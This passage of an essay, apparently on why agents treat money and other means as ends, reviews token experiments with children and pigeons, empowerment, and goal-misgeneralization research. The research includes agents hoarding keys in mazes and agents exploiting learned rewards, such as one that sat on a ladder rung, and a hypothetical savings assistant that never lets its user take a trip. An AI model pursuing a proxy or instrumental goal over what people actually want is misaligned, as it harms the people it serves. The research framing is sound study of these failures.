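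Two experiments with children are more relevant to money. In one, some children did a task and then saw a cue followed by a reward, while others only watched this happen to someone else. Both groups were later more likely than a control group to do things that produced the cue, even when no reward followed.

In the other, children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer. The discs didn't improve their performance at first, but did after the children saw others receive discs, without seeing what those others had done to get them. Rigoli and Lennon think the children inferred that their peers wanted the discs and came to want them too. This is the closest of these examples to a person valuing a currency before spending any. But the children might have assumed that the discs would be useful later, in which case they had learned about a means to something else. Telling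 them that the discs bought nothing, and checking that they believed it, would help to test this.

Rigoli and Lennon argue that these two kinds of learning have opposing effects when a society changes. New experiences of reward and punishment change what people want, while imitation preserves what the people around them already want. In their example, serfs in medieval France came to find obedience rewarding in itself, both because their lord punished disobedience and because they heard tales of others' misfortunes. Applied to money, the theory suggests that a child could come to want savings for their own sake by copying thrifty parents, and would keep wanting them for a while after inflation had made saving pointless. People tend to copy those who are similar to them, skilled or high in status, so a rich person's love of money might spread more easily than a poor person's.

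### A drive for control, or reasoning about means?

People learn the value of money quickly. One explanation is that they have a general drive toward empowerment, roughly the ability to influence their own future. On this view, hunger, thirst and other basic drives fade once satisfied, so they can't account for most of what people do. A drive toward empowerment could explain why children play, why people seek status and why they take to money so readily. A competing explanation is that people have many particular drives, including curiosity and a desire for others' approval, and want money because they can see that it would help satisfy them. On this view, people pursue fun and status for their own sake, and start doing so long before they could know that either might give them more control over their future.

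Empowerment has a mathematical definition:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(a; s′)

Here p(a) is any way of choosing actions a from state s, s′ is the state they lead to, and I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much can be learned about one variable from the other. If each action always leads to the same outcome, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. A learner in M can reach four, one for each good, so E is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In the field and the park, E is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. In M, E rises to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits when lamps go on sale and falls to 0 when the shop stops taking coins.

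This measure gives the right values for the lamp and the closed shop without using rewards, whereas POWER averages the value of a state over many reward functions. But empowerment still gives M 2 bits when the goal is the friend's company. A learner rewarded only for empowerment would fetch a coin that day and, if it could, never spend it, because holding a coat gives it 0 bits. The drive for empowerment is therefore more plausible as an approximation to people's long-term aims, with other drives determining when they spend.

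Fast learning is poor evidence for the drive, because learners without it can be just as fast. Tan and Hackenberg's pigeons worked for white tokens without special training because these led to tokens they already valued. People can learn even faster, because someone can tell them what a currency does. Suppose a shopkeeper announces that the shop will accept blue cards as well as coins. A planner adds this fact to its model and immediately values a blue card at 1 when it needs a coat. A goal-blind cache keeps the card's value at 0 until the card has been used. A goal-conditioned function can respond to the announcement only if its description of the card includes what the card buys.

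Lea and Webley describe some economists' view that a government can give paper money its value by declaring that it will accept the money for taxes. People who owe taxes then have a reason to want the notes before they have spent any. News can also remove value. In an experiment by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, people mostly stopped working for a prize after reading that it would reduce their pay.

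The evidence from instruction therefore favours some form of planning over a simple cache, but it doesn't favour means-end reasoning over an empowerment drive, because both predict that people will want a blue card as soon as they hear the announcement. An agent driven by empowerment also needs a model of what the card can do before it can tell how much control the card would give it.

Wanting control for its own sake and wanting vouchers only for what they buy lead to different choices when the extra options are useless. Suppose one voucher buys any one of a hundred things that a person will never want, and another buys only the coat they need. The first gives 6.64 bits of empowerment and the second gives none. Someone with a strong drive for control should work for the first voucher, or at least pay a little extra for a coat voucher that also covers the unwanted goods. Someone who wants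 vouchers only for what they buy would refuse to pay extra, provided they were sure that their wants wouldn't change and that nobody else would buy the voucher from them.

The pigeon experiments allow a rough version of this comparison, since a general (white) token always left more choices open than a specific one. When only water was scarce, four of six birds tended to prefer white tokens to red, which would fit a mild preference for having options. But when both food and water were scarce, the birds in the later experiment strongly preferred food tokens to general ones, even though a general token could buy the same food for one extra peck. If pigeons have a drive to keep options open, it was too weak to change that choice.

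## When the means displaces the end: keys and chests, and a three-state proof

It is hard to prove that a person or a pigeon wants tokens more than the things tokens buy, because nobody can directly check what either finds rewarding. Researchers choose the rewards when they train an artificial agent, so they can tell when it pursues something that never gave it a reward.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) describe such a case in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted a video game in which an agent moves through a maze containing keys and locked chests. The agent picks up any key it walks into. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. The agent gets a reward for opening a chest but not for picking up a key. The researchers trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes with twice as many chests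 as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

Half the keys in the test mazes have no chest to open, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. The top right corner of the screen displays the keys the agent is already carrying, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those.

A graph in the paper shows that the agent earned much less reward in the test mazes than in the training mazes. Detours alone needn't reduce the reward much. At the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, a 15-step detour lowers the value of the next chest by only 1.5 percent. But an agent that spends the rest of the episode reaching for its own inventory gets no reward from the chests it leaves closed.

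### Two rules that fit the same mazes

A training maze has three keys and six chests. Each key opens one chest, so at least three chests stay closed however well the agent plays. At every moment, the closed chests outnumber the keys the agent holds by at least three. One agent might value every key, while another values a key only while there is a chest for it to open. These two agents would behave identically in training and earn the same reward.

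Once each agent has found three keys in a test maze with six keys and three chests, the first fetches the other three and the second stops collecting. The same ambiguity arose with the goal-conditioned function because it had trained only on goods from the shop. That training was consistent with a coin helping with every goal and with a coin helping only to buy things.

The training mazes don't explain why the agent learned the first rule instead of the second. Koch and colleagues suggest this was partly because collecting keys is a less sparse objective than opening chests, and the two went together in training. They summarize the agent's behaviour as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This description predicts what the agent does, but they don't claim that the agent represents such a goal internally.

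The agent had only one goal, opening chests, in training and at test. A key therefore served a single end, unlike money, so the experiment can't show what an agent would learn about keys from pursuing many goals. It most resembles the coat test, in which the goal is familiar but the world has changed. Unlike a shopper who hasn't heard that the shop stopped taking coins, the agent in the maze could see every key and chest on the screen. A planner with that view would have counted the chests and stopped collecting keys once it had enough.

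We can't conclude from the agent's behavior that it had stored too high a value for keys, because agents of this type have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values and helps to train the actor. In a later version of the paper, Koch and colleagues compared the two parts in another game, CoinRun. Reaching the coin in this game gives the reward, so the coin is the end and not a means, as money would be. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the wall at the end.

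The critic's estimates were highest near that wall and hardly changed if the coin was missing. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. The key collector's behaviour doesn't show whether its critic overvalued keys or its actor grabbed them whatever the critic's estimate.

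### Does broader training fix it?

Thorstad expects broadly trained models to avoid this mistake. He argues that systems, like people, make fewer and milder errors of this kind as they grow more capable and experience a wider range of environments. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, it answered that this would be a poor strategy because the game rewards opened chests. He adds that his argument applies even more strongly to worse errors, and that many of the known examples depend on very simple systems.

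The answer is weak evidence about behaviour. GPT-4o was judging a strategy that Thorstad had described in words, whereas the maze agent had to learn from its rewards what mattered. Thorstad's version of the strategy is also cruder than the agent's, which still included opening chests. A model that rejects "collect keys and ignore the chests" might still collect more keys than it needs.

His argument about breadth is easier to test. The agent's training was already broad in one sense, because it covered 100,000 different mazes. But none of them had more keys than chests, so the agent never met a case like the swim in the river, where the means is useless.

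Two early experiments suggest that including such cases in training matters. Koch and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels. The more often it moved, the less often the agents ran past it, and even 2 percent made a large difference. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. When a monster runs into a shielded agent, the monster and the shield disappear. In longer episodes, agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix this, because those agents experienced stretches with no monsters left, when a shield has no use.

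In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested breadth directly in a rebuilt version of keys and chests. Most of their training mazes had three keys and ten chests. The rest (surplus-key mazes) had ten keys and three chests. They varied the share of surplus-key mazes from 0.001 to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison, then tested every agent in surplus-key mazes.

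With standard training, agents kept prioritizing keys over chests until surplus-key mazes made up about 10 percent of the total. A smaller share may not be enough because failing in those mazes barely lowers the average score. For example, if an agent scores 1 in ordinary mazes and 0 in surplus-key mazes, and 1 percent of the mazes have surplus keys, its average is 0.99 out of 1. Training never reaches a perfect score, so it may well stop there.

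The researchers compared this with methods in which a second program, called the adversary, chooses the training mazes. The adversary looks for mazes with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. In the example, the average regret is 0.01, but the regret in a surplus-key maze is 1, so the adversary would keep choosing those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent comes within ε of minimizing the worst regret an ideal adversary can find, its score is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the mazes available to the adversary. The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the maze.

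In practice, the results depended on how well the adversary could measure regret. One adversary could edit mazes as well as select them, and the researchers gave it the true best score for each maze. Its agents generalized well at every share above zero, even 0.001 percent. But when the same adversary had to use the agent's highest past score as its estimate of the best possible score, its agents did worse at keys and chests than agents with standard training. A surplus-key maze had only three chests, so the agent was unlikely to do well by luck. The estimated best score was therefore low, and so was the estimated regret when the agent failed.

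These experiments support Thorstad's argument, provided that the broader training includes situations in which the means is useless, and includes them often enough. A language model's training text surely describes many such situations, which makes his expectation plausible for simple cases like keys. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the rare situations, as it was in their mazes. If the reward function itself gave points for keys, training in more mazes would only teach the agent to collect keys there too.

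### A reward function that pays for the means

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study this second problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They distinguish a person's terminal goals, wanted for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are means to something else. The agent's designers don't know the person's true reward function r, so they train the agent on a substitute, the proxy r̂. The paper constructs an example in which a small proxy reward for an instrumental goal is disastrous, although such a reward might seem harmless, or even useful for guiding the agent along the route a person would take.

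The example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". A person saving for a big trip is one way to picture it.

| State | In the savings story | True reward | "Move" leads to | "Stay" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Ordinary life, with not enough saved | 0 | Instrumental, with probability ε; otherwise common | Common |
| Instrumental | Enough saved, while going without | −1 | Terminal | Instrumental |
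| Terminal | The trip | M | Common | Common |

The agent can stay in either of the first two states for any number of steps, but it must leave the terminal state after one. The process never ends, and the aim is to maximize the average reward per step, without discounting.

Suppose that M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. This cycle takes 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, an average of 99/102, or about 0.97 per step. No policy does better. The worst policy is to reach the instrumental state and stay there, which earns −1 per step forever.

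Suppose the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it gives 5 instead of −1. By the proxy, the full cycle earns (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore saves enough for the trip but never takes it, which is the worst thing it could do for the person. A much smaller error would have the same effect, since any proxy reward above 0.99 in the instrumental state makes staying there better.

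### How much mixing is too much?

The 5 in that example is an arbitrary number. Marklund and colleagues are mainly interested in proxies that go wrong in a particular way, by mixing the value of a state into its reward. They call this conflation. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β, a number above 0 and at most 1, if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

for some positive number c and some number k. These two numbers are there because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best. V* is the value function under the best policy. Without discounting, total reward would grow forever, so V* counts only how far each future reward is above or below the long-run average.

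In the savings example, the instrumental state is worth 97.06 more than the common state, because starting there saves an average of 100 steps of waiting, and each step is worth 0.97. The terminal state is worth 99.03 more than the common state. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the proxy at each degree of conflation is easy to work out:

| β | Proxy reward, instrumental | Proxy reward, terminal | Proxy average, full cycle | Proxy average, staying | True average of the policy the proxy favours |
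|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | −0.02 | 99.99 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 99.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 99.97 | 1.00 | 1.94 | −1 |
| 1 | 97.06 | 99.03 | 1.92 | 97.06 | −1 |

Conflation does no harm until β passes about 0.02, after which the agent does as badly as possible. The proxy that gave 5 has a degree of about 0.06. When M is large and ε is small, the threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, so it shrinks as the trip becomes more rewarding and harder to repeat.

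This is the idea behind the paper's first theorem. For any degree of conflation, however slight, an agent that maximizes the proxy will earn an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. So no degree is small enough to be safe in every version of the example, but slight conflation isn't always disastrous. At M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a degree of 0.01 is harmless.

Marklund and colleagues trace the danger to two properties of the environment. The agent can't visit high-reward states often, and it can spend unlimited time in some states that have high value but low reward. Money often has the second property, because people can hold it indefinitely.

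In the coin world, a one-off reward for getting the coin has to exceed 0.9 to draw the learner away from the friend. If the learner could wait in M and collect a reward of c on every step, a much smaller reward would stop it from ever spending the coin. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 10c and buying a coat is worth 1, so any c above 0.1 would be enough. At a discount factor of 0.99, any c above 0.01 would be enough.

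Rewarding a means doesn't have to cause this. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method by Ng, Harada and Russell that adds extra rewards without changing which policies are best. It rewards an increase in some measure of progress and penalizes an equal decrease by the same amount. With this method, an agent would be rewarded for accumulating savings but not for continuing to hold them. The agent in the savings example goes wrong because the proxy rewards it again on every step for having reached the same point.

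### Learning the wrong reward from the right choices

Designers can make this mistake by hand, for example by giving a racing agent points for passing markers on the way to the finish. Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with reward functions that a program learns from people's choices. In a common method, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, a person compares two short stretches of behaviour, h and h′, and picks the better one. The program assumes that the probability of picking h is

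σ( total r̂ in h − total r̂ in h′ )

The logistic function σ turns a difference into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The program then looks for the rewards r̂ that best explain the choices.

But people also care about where a stretch of behaviour leaves them. In the model that Marklund and colleagues use, the person adds the value of the final state to the rewards along the way:

σ( total r in h + V*(end of h) − total r in h′ − V*(end of h′) )

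For someone in the coin world who doesn't yet know what they will need, the average values are 1 for the coin, 0.25 for the field and 0 for the park. None of these places gives any reward. Under the second formula, this person picks the coin over the field with probability σ(0.75), or 68 percent, and over the park with probability σ(1), or 73 percent. Because the program can account for these preferences only through reward, it fits a reward for the coin that is 0.75 higher than the field's and 1 higher than the park's. The rewards it learns are therefore the values 1, 0.25 and 0, up to an added constant.

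The paper's second theorem generalizes this. The learned reward is V* plus a constant if the person compares single steps that start from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and there is unlimited data. Conflation is then as high as possible, so disaster no longer requires a large M. By the third theorem, when ε is 0.01, an agent trained on the learned reward stays in the instrumental state whenever M is above about 1.01. If the person compares longer stretches, their choices reflect more of the true reward, and the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

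An assistant that learned from our everyday choices could misread our attitude to money in this way. Suppose it watches someone choose the cheaper flat, put off a holiday and take an extra shift instead of spending the evening with a friend. Each choice makes sense if the person is saving for the holiday, but also if they like having money for its own sake. If the assistant settled on the second explanation and managed the person's savings, it would keep putting off the holiday to save more money.

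More choices of the same kind wouldn't help it, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data. It would need data on what the person does when money is separated from its uses, such as whether they would still take the extra shift for a currency they knew to be worthless.

Some evidence suggests that people's feedback works like this. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ho and others, which found that people often reward an action for how good it is in the long run, and that an agent that takes this feedback as immediate reward can end up staying in unrewarding states. They also describe agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward function gave points for being close to success, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

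The theory is still narrow. Marklund and colleagues note that their first theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general result for future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real cases, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. The proofs assume that the agent finds the best policy for its proxy and that nobody intervenes. In practice, a person whose assistant never let them go on holiday would complain, and its makers would presumably correct it. The researchers accept this, but worry that the corrected assistant would find another means to reward itself with, and that each new means would need its own correction.

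### Telling the two mistakes apart

The maze agent that collects keys and the assistant that won't spend money behave similarly, but their errors arise at different stages. The maze agent had the right reward function and generalized wrongly from it. The assistant's error came earlier, when a program incorrectly inferred what the person wanted, so the assistant could generalize perfectly and still refuse to spend money.

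| | Keys and chests | Conflated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward used in training | Correct: opened chests | Wrong: includes some of the value of the means |
| Score on that reward when the agent hoards | Low | High |
| Effect of more training where hoarding is useless | Corrects the agent | Makes hoarding more reliable |
| What would fix it | Mazes with surplus keys | A better account of why people choose as they do |

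The second row gives a practical test. If an agent hoards and its training reward falls, the problem is probably how the agent generalized. If the reward stays high while the person is unhappy, the reward function needs fixing. The test requires a record of the reward function, which exists for artificial agents but not for Mill's lover of money.

Both mistakes can occur in the same system. A learned reward function is trained on a limited set of choices, so it can generalize badly too. If all the choices came from people who were short of money, a program that correctly separated reward from value might still overestimate how much a rich person wants a higher balance.
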